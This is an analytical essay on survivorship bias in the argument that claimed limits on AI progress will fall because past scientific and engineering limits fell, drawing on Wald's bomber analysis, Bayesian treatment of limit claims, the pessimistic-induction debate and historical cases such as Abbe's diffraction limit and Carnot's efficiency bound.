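# Survivorship bias in arguing from broken scientific limits to AI progress

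## The argument from broken limits and the objection to it

People who make the argument from broken limits point to earlier limits that competent scientists or engineers named and later generations passed. They infer that a limit claimed for artificial intelligence (AI) today will probably be passed too. Critics reply that the earlier cases are a sample distorted by survivorship bias, because people retell the limits that were passed and seldom mention the ones that held.

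The writer Garrison Lovely makes a recent version of the argument in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026), an essay written about a year before it was published. He counts at least three rounds of headlines since 2022 about AI hitting a "wall", while measured capabilities kept improving. He compares this to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double roughly every two years. For decades, people pointed to one physical limit or another and predicted the end of Moore's law. Lovely writes that these claims "weren't necessarily wrong, but they missed the bigger picture", because when one approach reached its limit, researchers moved to the next. He thinks AI is much the same. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, makes a similar point about sceptics who keep predicting a wall, according to jvq.pages.dev's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a summary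 of his views.

Lovely does not set the inference out formally. Written in steps, and a little more strongly than he puts it, it goes like this:

1. For decades, people named limits that would end Moore's law.
2. Chip-making got past those limits.
3. So claimed limits on technical progress usually give way. (This step needs a base rate.)
4. People now claim that AI is close to a limit.
5. Their claim is no better grounded than the earlier ones.
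6. So the limit claimed for AI will probably give way too, and reports of it deserve little weight.

A base rate is the share of all limit claims of a given kind that fail within a given time. The history of chips provides examples of failed claims but not the total number of claims, so saying that such claims "usually" fail is a guess.

Lovely also supports the third step with a mechanism. Progress from any single idea tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Researchers work on many ideas at once, and successive S-curves can add up to a smooth exponential. If AI research works like that, we can infer little about overall progress from the flattening of one idea. But a new idea has to take over each time an old one flattens. The only AI example Lovely gives in any detail is the arrival of "reasoning" models (which work through a problem step by step before answering)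 at about the time of the 2024 "wall". One example is some evidence, but not much to extrapolate from. Lovely also concedes that this growth cannot go on forever and that nobody knows when it will stop.

The late-2021 post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* makes a more guarded form of the argument. It argues that "a history of false alarms should give you some caution" about the next alarm, unless that alarm has a qualitatively better justification, and it accepts that Moore's law will end. This version needs much weaker historical evidence, because it requires only that past alarms were unreliable and makes no claim about how often limits in general fall.

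### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection while ignoring those that did not. The usual illustration is a story about bombers in the Second World War, though the popular version differs somewhat from the documents.

According to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2014), American officers brought the statistician Abraham Wald a table of bullet holes per square foot on planes returning from Europe: 1.11 on the engines, 1.73 on the fuselage, 1.55 on the fuel system and 1.8 elsewhere. They wanted to put armour where the holes were most concentrated. Wald told them to put it on the engines, because the planes with holes in their engines had not come back. Ellenberg says the military quickly followed this advice and was still following it during the Korean and Vietnam wars.

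Wald did work on the problem, at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. His memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), have no officers in them and a great deal of algebra. The part that bears on armour is short. Suppose a share γ of all hits land on some part of the plane, and a plane survives a hit there with probability *s*. Let *q* be the probability of surviving a hit when nobody knows where it landed. Then the share δ of hits that inspectors find on that part, looking only at planes that returned, is

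δ = γ × *s* / *q*, which gives *s* = (δ / γ) × *q*.

Wald works an example with invented numbers. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. If earlier hits do not weaken a plane, then the planes that return with two hits are a fraction *q*² of all the planes that took two, and likewise for the other counts. Dividing each count by the right power of *q* and adding up must therefore give the 160 planes that were not unscathed:

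68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85. The engines take up 35 of the plane's 130 square feet, or 26.9 per cent, but have only 39 of the 202 holes, or 19.3 per cent. The chance of surviving a hit on the engines is therefore (0.193 / 0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61. For the fuselage, which has more than its share of the holes, the same calculation gives 0.95.

Ellenberg's table comes from this example. Dividing Wald's invented hits by his invented areas (39/35, 78/45, 31/20 and 54/30) gives exactly the table's four figures, so they are not combat data. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for sources for the rest of the story and found only the memoranda and two vague mentions in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group. Casselman called most of the tale "plausible reconstruction", but later withdrew part of the complaint when the statistician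 Stephen Stigler pointed him to a further note by Wallis. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes the note. In it, Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell uniformly over the plane.

There is a witness to the officers' mistake, but none to the scene in which Wald corrects them. The closest he comes to advice in the memoranda is a remark that figures like his could serve as "guides for locating protective armor".

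Wald also shows in the memoranda that the returning planes alone cannot settle which areas are vulnerable, and this matters more for the argument about limits than the point about armour does. Suppose a plane has two areas, and every hole on every returning plane is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal. The holes fit both explanations equally well, and inspecting more returning planes would not help. Wald solved this by using other evidence. The known dispersion of the guns, or a trial with dummy bullets, can show where hits land before any plane is lost.

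Sometimes a researcher can recover the missing cases and measure the bias. Ellenberg gives an example from finance. In one large category of mutual funds, those that still existed at the end of 2004 had grown by an average of 178.4 per cent since 1995. When the firm Savant Capital included the funds that no longer existed, the average fell to 134.5 per cent. The bias was large, but the corrected return was still well above zero, which shows that a biased sample can exaggerate a real trend.

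### The limits nobody retells

The word "survivor" is awkward when applied to limits, because a broken limit is one that did not survive. The survivor is the story about the broken limit, and the limits that held correspond to the missing planes.

Limits that hold go missing because they produce no event to report. When a limit falls, there is a date, a discoverer and usually an expert who was wrong. A limit that holds becomes a line in a textbook, like the rule that no heat engine can turn all the heat it absorbs into work, or a project nobody attempts, which leaves very little for a historian to count. Someone who reads popular histories of science will therefore meet a long run of limits that fell, and will be in Wald's position with his two-area plane. Perhaps most limits fall, or perhaps most stand and nobody writes about them, and more stories of the same sort would fit both explanations.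 The counterpart of the dummy bullets would be a list of limit claims that someone drew up without regard to how they turned out.

A defender of Lovely can answer that Moore's law is one long series in one industry rather than a set of anecdotes, so its failed predictions can be set beside the successful ones. That is a fair reply about chips, but someone still chose Moore's law over other series. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a summary of an analysis in that magazine, compares Moore's law with four other trends from the same era. Dennard's law, on power consumption, has ended. Kryder's law, on the density of magnetic storage, has slowed sharply. Keck's law, on the capacity of optical fibre, is flattening, and Koomey's law, on computation per joule of energy, has begun to slow. Moore's law has itself slowed. A writer who took Dennard's law as the model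 for AI would reach the opposite conclusion from Lovely's. Moore's law is the best known of the five, and it would probably be less well known if it had stopped early.

### Kinds of limit and grounds for claiming one

A *limit claim* is a dated statement that some quantity cannot pass a given value, or that nobody can do some task. The philosopher Auguste Comte made one in 1835 when he wrote that astronomers would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The 2021 post quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that "Moore's Law has finished". This barely qualifies as a limit claim, because it gives no figure that could prove Huang or his critics wrong. The post's sequel, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, notes that Huang still calls the law dead.

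A limit is *violated* if the law or estimate behind it turns out to be false. Comte's limit was violated, since he assumed that chemistry needs a sample, and within a few decades physicists were reading the composition of stars from their light. A limit is *circumvented* if it remains true under its assumptions but people reach the goal by dropping one of them. For example, the wavelength of light limits how fine a circuit it can print, and chip-makers printed finer circuits by using shorter wavelengths. The diffraction limit in microscopy was also circumvented. A *broken* limit is one that was violated or circumvented. A *standing* limit is one that nobody has broken so far, though someone may later. An example is Rolf Landauer's 1961 result on the minimum heat that erasing a bit releases.

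Lovely's remark that the doubters were not necessarily wrong describes limits that were circumvented. His cases therefore show only that a true limit on one method need not stop a field if the limit depends on an assumption that somebody can drop. Determining whether a limit claimed for AI depends on such an assumption requires examining that limit, not the history of chips.

Claims about limits also differ in what supports them. Some rest on a proof, such as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Unless the proof contains an error, the only way around the limit is to change the task, for instance by accepting a program that answers only in most cases. Landauer's bound rests on physical law, and violating it would mean revising thermodynamics.

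An engineering or cost estimate is weaker ground for a limit, because it depends on present materials, designs and budgets, so money or a better design can move it. The 2021 post argued against the claim that AI could not get much more out of scale because device scaling had stalled and scaling out much further was uneconomical. That claim rests on this kind of estimate, as does a worry in the MIT Technology Review analysis that six of the largest data-centre operators, on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, are adding capacity faster than the electrical grid can power it.

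The remaining ground for expecting a limit is an extrapolated trend, in which someone sees a curve begin to flatten and expects it to keep flattening. A curve alone doesn't explain why its trend should continue, whether it is flattening or rising.

There is no reason to expect these four kinds of claim to fail at the same rate. A *reference class* (the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate) that combines proofs with cost estimates will give a number that fits neither. If most broken limits were cost estimates, their fall is poor evidence against Landauer's limit. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of assuming that room below a physical limit means someone can afford to use it. The MIT Technology Review analysis finds the widest gap between current technology and the limits of physics in computing speed, at roughly 35 orders of magnitude (a factor of one followed by 35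 zeros). Physics is evidently not about to stop computers from getting faster, but the five trends slowed anyway, for reasons to do with engineered systems.

### Whether a limit falls, and when

Suppose someone proposes a limit in 2026 and it is broken in 2050. A historian will list it among the broken limits, but a planner who accepted it in 2026 and only needed a forecast to 2035 will have been right. People who argue from broken limits tend to conclude that a limit will fall and then assume it will fall in time to matter for a forecast, which is a separate question.

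In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) offers two maxims, "Things work until they don't" and "Things don't work until they do." He illustrates them with steam engines, which pumped water out of coal mines from 1712 but became much more efficient only 57 years later, with the separate condenser. Steamships could cross an ocean at a profit from about 1838, and the steam turbine followed in 1884. By around 1900, steam was no longer the best answer to new problems. It lost the competition for cars and never suited aeroplanes. Transport kept improving without it, so the limit applied to steam as a method, not to transport as a field. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) may reach their limits in the same way, but he does not claim to know when.

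Brooks and Lovely agree on more than their titles suggest. Both expect particular methods to stop yielding progress, and neither says when. They differ on how soon replacements arrive. Lovely argues that researchers have so far found the next approach soon enough to keep overall progress going. Brooks holds that all new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical, so he wants people working now on successors to the current methods. If he is right, a field can get past every limit it meets and still spend twenty years stuck at one of them. Even a complete list of broken limits therefore cannot settle the disagreement unless it also records how long each limit stood.

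## What a list of broken limits can and cannot prove

Three numbers determine how far a list of famous limits misleads its readers. Let *b* be the share of all limits that people have broken so far. Let *r* be the probability that writers recount a broken limit, and *s* the probability that they recount a standing one. A fraction *br* of all limits are then both broken and recounted, and a fraction (1 − *b*)*s* are standing and recounted. The broken share of the recounted list is therefore

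*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

Suppose that one limit in five has been broken (*b* = 0.2), and that writers describe half of the broken limits (*r* = 0.5) and one in fifty of those still standing (*s* = 0.02). Out of 1,000 limits, 200 are broken and 800 stand, and writers describe 100 of the broken ones and 16 of the standing ones. Someone who knows only those 116 will think that 86 per cent of limits have been broken, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

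These numbers are invented, but the structure is general, and it is easier to see in odds. The odds that a limit on the list is broken are the true odds multiplied by *r*/*s*. In the example the true odds are 1 to 4, writers are 25 times as likely to recount a broken limit as a standing one, and the list shows odds of 25 to 4. Wald's correction for bullet holes has the same form. Running the calculation backwards gives the true shares that could lie behind a list in which 86 per cent of the limits are broken:

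| How many times likelier writers are to recount a broken limit | True share of limits broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 100 | 6% |

Nobody can tell from the list which row is correct, however long the list is. A list of only broken limits fits any value of *b* above zero. A list compiled without regard to outcomes would make *r* and *s* equal. Without such a list, a historian needs an independent estimate of *r*/*s*.

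### What survives the selection

A biased list can still refute a general claim. If someone argues that a limit must hold because every competent physicist accepts it, one limit that every competent physicist accepted and that was later broken is enough to refute the argument, however the example was found.

The list also shows how limits were broken. Chip-makers printed finer circuits by changing the wavelength of the light, and anyone facing a new limit can ask whether it also depends on a quantity that somebody could change. The recorded methods worked, however many failed attempts went unrecorded. But the list does not show how common each method is. Writers probably prefer stories about an overturned law to stories about a new light source, and if so, overturned laws make up a larger share of the stories than of the broken limits.

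### A limit claim as testimony

So far the question has been how often limits fall, but people who cite old false alarms are often questioning how far to trust those who announce limits. Such an announcement is testimony, and we can weigh it with Bayes' rule. The rule updates the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) to its probability after the evidence (the posterior), based on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

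Say that a ceiling *binds* if it really does stop progress within the period that matters. Suppose the prior probability that one binds is 30 per cent, and that commentators announce a ceiling in 80 per cent of the cases where one binds and in 60 per cent of the cases where none does. In 1,000 such cases, the numbers come out like this:

| | A ceiling binds | No ceiling binds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
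| Commentators announce one | 240 | 420 | 660 |
| They announce none | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

After an announcement, the probability that a ceiling binds is 240/660, or about 36 per cent. These commentators have a poor record. Of their 660 announcements, 420 were false, so a historian could compile a long list of their errors. Their announcements are still weak evidence of a ceiling, because the commentators make them slightly more often when there is one. Their silence is also evidence, because the probability falls to 60/340, or about 18 per cent, when they announce nothing.

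If commentators announce ceilings equally often whether or not one binds, the posterior stays at 30 per cent, whether that common rate is 60 per cent or 95 per cent. A listener who learns that the announcements are this uninformative should ignore them and return to their earlier belief.

A poor record supports the opposite conclusion only if claimants announce a ceiling more often where none binds than where one does. With the two rates swapped (60 per cent where a ceiling binds and 80 per cent where none does), the posterior drops to 24 per cent, and an announcement becomes mild evidence against a ceiling. This might happen, since sceptics may write most about a field when it is in the news, and it may be in the news because it is advancing quickly. But a collection of false alarms cannot establish this, because it fills only one cell of the table, the 420, and the comparison also requires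 the other three.

*Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives a medical example that shows how a test can be informative even when most of its positive results are wrong. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case, but it also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Yet a positive result raises the probability of illness twentyfold, from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A doctor who had seen only the false alarms would therefore be wrong to tell the next patient who tested positive that the result was a sign of health.

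Lovely concludes both that reports of a wall "deserve little weight" and that the wall will probably give way. The first claim follows if the people making the reports have shown no ability to tell real walls from imaginary ones, but the second does not follow from their record. In the example, the 70 per cent chance that no ceiling binds comes entirely from the prior. The more guarded 2021 post on Moore's law makes only the first claim, and is better supported.

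A defender of Lovely can correctly reply that if claimants announce ceilings without regard to the facts, the announced ceilings are a fair sample of all cases, and the share that proved real is an estimate of the prior. If twenty ceilings were announced in one industry and all proved false, that would be a reason to set the prior for the twenty-first well below 30 per cent. But this argument requires a complete list of the announcements, and an industry that the historian did not pick because its growth had continued. As long as a trend is still running, every earlier prediction that it would be over by now is automatically false.

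Repeated announcements are also weaker evidence than they seem. Under the original rates, a second independent announcement would raise the probability from 36 to 43 per cent. But people who announce walls tend to look at the same results and read each other, so a second announcement usually adds less than that. Relying on testimony alone is a last resort, since the listener can check a proof or a cost estimate if the claimant offers one.

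### The pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction, which philosophers of science have debated for decades, has nearly the same structure. Its premise is a list of theories that scientists once accepted and later abandoned, and its conclusion is that scientists will abandon their present theories too. Philosophers usually trace it to Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981).

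Laudan was attacking scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Realists often argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan answered with a list of twelve theories that succeeded even though, according to current science, their central terms refer to nothing. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of combustion, the caloric theory (in which heat is a fluid) and the ether thought to carry light. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light implied, surprisingly, that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and an experiment confirmed it.

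Laudan wrote that his list "could be extended ad nauseam". He supposed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to something, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. He introduced this ratio with "I daresay" and admitted that a proper test would need an extensive sifting of the historical record, which he could not carry out there. Six out of seven is 86 per cent, the same as the share of broken limits in the example at the start of this section. Nobody has measured how much more likely philosophers are to bring up an abandoned theory than a surviving one, but if they were 25 times as likely, we would see Laudan's ratio even if only about 19 per cent of successful theories had been abandoned.

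Laudan thought the selection ran the other way. He accused realists of knowing only "whiggish" histories, which cover only the past theories that resemble today's. That is a reasonable complaint about textbooks. It also shows that the direction of the bias depends on who compiled the list, so always lowering the count of failures won't correct for it.

How much the bias matters depends on what Laudan used his list of old theories to show. Park (2011), in *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction*, points out that Laudan's 1981 article uses them as counterexamples to the link between success and truth, and never infers that current theories are false. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, likewise takes the conclusion to be about what success is evidence for, and to hold even if every current theory were true. Park (2018), in *The Grand Pessimistic Induction*,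 quotes a 1977 book in which Laudan did forecast that current theories could be expected to "suffer a similar fate". Unlike the 1981 argument, that forecast needs a representative sample, and it is the one that resembles the argument about AI.

### Biased statistics

Park's main objection in 2011 was that Laudan's list shows that *some* successful past theories failed, while the induction works only if *most* did. Anyone can write a rival list of past theories that scientists still accept, such as the oxygen theory, which replaced the phlogiston theory, and the kinetic theory of heat, which replaced caloric and explains heat as the motion of particles. Park calls the result an optimistic induction and thinks that the two inductions cancel out. He then argues that the optimistic list is much longer, since twentieth-century science added so many terms, such as "electron" and "DNA", that scientists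 still use.

Cancelling one hand-picked list with another seems fair. The further claim about numbers is weaker, because the twentieth-century theories have had less time to fail. Many of them are censored cases, meaning that observation ended before anyone could see whether they would fail.

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, tries to turn this weakness into a strength by measuring the history of science by the amount of work done instead of in years. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. By his estimate, scientists have done at least 95 per cent of all scientific work since 1915 and at least 80 per cent since 1950. They had abandoned all twelve theories on Laudan's list more than a century before he wrote, so those failures fall within the first 5 per cent of the work. He concludes that a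 sample from so small and early a part of science is "not representative". He finds almost no changes in the 50 to 80 years before his paper among the most successful theories, such as evolution and the periodic table.

He backs this up with a calculation. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about three million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. With over six million articles now appearing each year, the same rate would produce more than six such changes a year, which is not happening.

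The calculation assumes that theories face tests in proportion to the number of articles, an assumption Fahrbach says needs more work. He also restricts his claim to the "most successful" theories and leaves fundamental physics out of his examples. This reintroduces some selection, because a theory that had run into trouble would hardly count as most successful. The problem he raises still applies to limits. A limit that stood for fifty years while three people worked on it has passed a much easier test than one that stood for five years while an entire industry tried to break it.

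The philosopher K. Brad Wray objects to the special status this gives the present. Wray (2018), *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls the appeal to recent science "a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege". If scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date about four-fifths of it was done in the preceding 46 years. A physicist in 1880 could have said that most of science was recent and that the ether theory had survived all of it. Laudan recalls that James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. So a long run of recent stability is some evidence, but people have had it before and been wrong.

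### Why the count is hard to use

Another objection to the induction would apply even if Laudan's ratio were exactly right. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the conclusion does not follow from the historical premises, so there is no need to attack them. Saatsi explains the reasoning, which is the same as for a medical test. Imagine 1,000 past theories, of which eight were true. All eight succeeded, and so did 5 per cent of the false ones, about 50. Among the successful theories, false ones then outnumber true ones by six to one, as Laudan supposed. Yet success was a good test, since every true theory passed it and only one false theory in twenty did. The record was poor because true theories were scarce, and it need not continue if they are now more common.

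Saatsi replies that nobody can count the large pool of false and unsuccessful theories on which the argument depends. The rate of false positives changes depending on whether the pool includes only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything published in a journal. Estimating a base rate for limits raises the same problem. A chief executive's remark to reporters and a derivation in a physics journal can both be limit claims, and the base rate will depend heavily on whether one counts the remarks.

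Saatsi also describes the turnover fallacy, an objection that the philosopher Marc Lange made in 2002. Suppose a company's board has ten members and has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. All 240 changes could have been to one seat, while the other nine members stayed throughout, so a new member can't conclude from the total that most of the board will be gone within a year. Likewise, a long list of abandoned theories might come from a few unstable subjects. Fahrbach notes that Laudan's examples come from many sciences, so this does not seem to be what went wrong with that list.

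The worry is more serious for limits. Dozens of failed predictions about the end of Moore's law all concern one limit, like dozens of changes to one seat. They are good evidence about predictions in chip-making, but very little evidence of how many other fields have a limit that has never moved. Saatsi thinks the turnover fallacy doesn't apply to Laudan's argument, because its conclusion is about truth and not the future. The argument about AI is a forecast, so this defence isn't available to it.

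Lange also stated that a sound forecast requires the premise that at most past *moments*, most of the theories accepted *at that moment* were false. To apply this to limits, a historian should choose a date, list the limits that experts accepted then, and follow each of them forward. Doing this for several dates would prevent one industry whose limits are often broken from dominating the list.

### Mizrahi's random sample

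Moti Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to replace the anecdotes with a sample. He searched three Oxford reference works (dictionaries of chemistry and of physics, and a companion to the history of modern science) for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries, chose 40 at random, and sorted them by whether scientists now accept what they describe. He counted 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and 5 as debated (including superstrings and the multiverse).

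An earlier sample of Mizrahi's had produced a similar result. He drew 40 theories from 124 dictionary entries, and 15 per cent had been abandoned, or 27 per cent counting the debated ones. Wray called that work "preliminary" and thought it premature to settle the matter on 40 theories and 40 laws. Mizrahi presents the larger search as his answer to Wray, although the new sample again contains 40 items.

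Forty entries are enough to rule out that most of the 1,046 describe something abandoned. With 3 abandoned entries out of 40, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 per cent, and counting all five debated entries as failures too raises the upper end to about 36 per cent. Generalising from dictionary entries to the history of science is more doubtful.

Editors of a current dictionary of physics have little reason to include theories that physicists have dropped. Two critics made this point about the earlier sample, which came from three reference works on current science and one historical companion. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post, asks whether the percentages would change if one used only the historical companion, and adds that recent theories have had less time to meet contrary evidence. Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Global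 and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, also suspects that current theories are over-represented. Mizrahi replies that the dictionaries do contain discarded theories such as phlogiston and caloric, and that the historical companion covers everything since the Renaissance. His reply shows that *r* is above zero, but not that it equals *s*.

The selection formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. Excluding the debated entries, 3 out of 35 posits are abandoned, or 9 per cent. If editors are five times as likely to include an accepted posit as an abandoned one, the true share of abandoned posits is 32 per cent. At ten times it is 48 per cent, and at twenty times 65 per cent. Mizrahi's conclusion that most posits survive therefore holds unless the editors' preference for current science is roughly elevenfold or more. It is unknown whether the preference is that strong, but a factor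 of eleven does not seem absurd for a dictionary of chemistry.

The sorting is also open to doubt. Mizrahi lists epigenesis as abandoned, but in a list by the philosopher Kyle Stanford that Park reproduces, epigenetic theories replaced an earlier account of how embryos develop. The accepted column lists ions, ion pairs, counterions, radical ions and the ion atmosphere separately, though their risks of being abandoned are hardly independent. Counting limits has the same problem, because one physical law can be counted as a dozen engineering limits.

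Mizrahi's additional evidence is weaker. He searched journal articles from the early 1980s to 2016 for "posit" and its variants, took 50 results each from the life sciences and physics, and found 32 and 42 current posits respectively. He compares these with the twelve abandoned posits on Laudan's list. But articles from those decades will mostly discuss what scientists then believed, and twelve is only the number of examples Laudan chose to print. Mizrahi also notes that the concepts of oxygen and the molecule have lasted more than two centuries, while phlogiston and caloric each lasted less than one. These examples show that some posits endure, but, like Laudan's list, they don't show how many.

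He says nobody denies the weaker conclusion that current theories *could* be overturned, and that it takes no history to show it. The same is true of a limit claimed for AI. Old cases only illustrate that it could be broken, unless they show how often such limits are broken or how to get past this particular one.

### One field at a time

By 2015, according to Park, Wray had come to accept part of the case against the induction. He warned against grouping together theories "developed under very different circumstances". Ruhmkorff responds to this concern by proposing inductions confined to a single field and method, and takes his example from medicine. He thinks these can work, but that an induction over all of science is hopeless.

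The epidemiologist John Ioannidis examined 45 medical studies from leading journals, each with more than 1,000 citations. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16 per cent of them and found effects less than half as large for another 16 per cent. Nobody had retested 24 per cent. Of the retested findings, 41 per cent had failed or shrunk by more than half. One of the failures was a 1991 study in which hormone therapy appeared to protect women against coronary disease. Larger studies in 1998 and 2002 found it harmful. In a comparison group of less cited articles, the failure rate was 33 per cent.

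This is much better evidence than a list of famous mistakes, because Ioannidis chose the studies by their citations, regardless of whether they later failed. Published findings are also easy to count, unlike theories. The studies date from 1990 to 2003, so methods had little time to change. Ioannidis could also say something about why studies failed. Five of the six that had not assigned patients at random were contradicted, and the studies that failed tended to be smaller. Ruhmkorff acknowledges that some findings may have failed after 2004, when Ioannidis stopped counting, which would make 41 per cent too low. Others may have gone untested because doctors considered them settled, which would make it too high.

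His conclusion, that we should have less confidence in the first prominent study of a medical question, is also modest. A failure rate of 41 per cent is no reason to believe the opposite of what such a study found, and it has no bearing on the germ theory of disease. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, complains that pessimists never say *when* current theories will fall, so nobody can prove them wrong. This is much less of a problem for an induction over studies published and retested within a few years.

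Ruhmkorff adds a reason why past failures can count in favour of the next candidate. If Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he suspects the sixth more, rather than inferring that nobody committed the murder. Ruhmkorff also describes an urn that starts with 99 white balls and one red ball, which represents the true theory. There is a 10 per cent chance that the red ball has leaked out. After 50 white balls in a row, that chance rises to 18 per cent, and after 90 it is 53 per cent.

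The urn also works for ceilings, if the red ball is the real ceiling and the white balls are the mistaken ones that people announce. A run of white balls makes it more likely that the urn contains no real ceiling, but it also makes the *next* announcement more likely to be right. The chance that the next ball is red rises from 0.9 per cent at the start to 4.7 per cent after 90 white ones. Both probabilities can rise because fewer mistaken candidates remain. Ruhmkorff doubts that the urn describes science well, since nobody starts with a full set of candidates, and the result depends on the initial 10 per cent. The same doubts apply to limits, where people can keep inventing new ones.

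For fields without a citation database, Ruhmkorff suggests asking historians which theories scientists accepted and when, how they arrived at them, and when, if ever, they gave them up. Theories that still stand would stay in the sample as censored cases. Medical statisticians treat patients who are alive when a study ends the same way, counting the years each is known to have survived without guessing at the rest. A similar list of limits would need the date of each claim, the grounds for it, and the date it was disproved or last known to stand.

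## Famous limits that fell and less famous ones that held

Records show when the best-known limits were claimed, on what grounds, and whether they held. These cases cannot provide a base rate, but they show in detail how some limits fell and why others have held.

### Four limits that fell

In *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops* (1873), Ernst Abbe, a physicist who designed microscopes for Carl Zeiss's workshop, set out how fine a detail any microscope could show. Fine detail in a specimen splits the light passing through it into a direct beam and diffracted beams, which spread more widely the finer the detail is. Abbe reported that when he blocked the diffracted beams just above the lens, a pattern of about 100 lines per millimetre looked like an even surface at any magnification. He concluded that a microscope cannot separate two details so close together that even the first diffracted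 beam misses the lens, and that nobody would ever get appreciably below half the wavelength of blue light, or about 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) describes two ways round this limit. Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed stimulated emission depletion (STED) in 1994, and Hell had images by about 1999. In STED, a laser makes fluorescent molecules glow in a spot as small as diffraction allows, and a second, ring-shaped beam switches off all but those at the centre. In 2006 Eric Betzig and his collaborators reached 10 nanometres by switching on a few molecules at a time and calculating the centre of each blur. Both methods avoid the limit's assumption that everything in the spot shines at once.

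Electrons have far shorter wavelengths than light, so electron microscopes passed Abbe's figure in the 1930s, but they met a limit of their own. In 1936 Otto Scherzer proved that a round electron lens always blurs the image if its fields are constant and no electric charge sits in the beam's path. Rose, in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy*, puts the resulting resolution at about a hundred times the electrons' wavelength. In 1947 Scherzer showed that dropping any one of these conditions would allow a correction, and engineers began building correctors the next year. The devices worked in principle, but the microscopes were too unstable for the images to improve, and funding agencies around the world eventually refused to pay for more. Rose, Maximilian Haider and Knut Urban got money from the Volkswagen Foundation in 1991, and in July 1997 their corrector improved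 a microscope's resolution from 0.24 to about 0.12 nanometres, although Scherzer's theorem is still true of round lenses.

In a magazine article in October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted that anyone could make a successful flying machine from steel, cloth and wire and drive it by steam or electricity, partly because weight grows faster than wing area as a machine gets bigger. A list of failed predictions in Quartz describes this as a mathematical argument that heavier-than-air flight was physically impossible, but it was an engineering estimate, and Newcomb allowed that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents. The estimate was wrong. The Wrights used a light petrol engine, which, as Quartz notes, was missing from his analysis. Steam engines also improved enough for the Besler brothers to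 fly a steam-powered biplane in 1933.

In the 1930s the physicists Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau argued that a crystal one atom thick could not exist, because thermal motion would shake its atoms out of place. The displacement grows without bound as the sheet widens, but only logarithmically, so a small sheet can hold together. In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues used sticky tape to peel graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, from graphite and laid it on a silicon wafer. The wafer supports the sheet, and slight ripples out of the plane help to steady it when it hangs free. Peierls and Landau were right about an infinite flat sheet, so graphene got around their limit rather than disproving it.

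### Four limits that held

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no heat engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. If one could, its output could run the reversible engine backwards, returning all the heat to its source with some work left over, which would be perpetual motion. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of the cold and hot sides, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 °C and a river at 20 °C, the limit is 66 per cent. The Paris Academy of Sciences had already announced in 1775 that it would stop examining perpetual-motion machines. Inventors have kept proposing them since, and none has worked.

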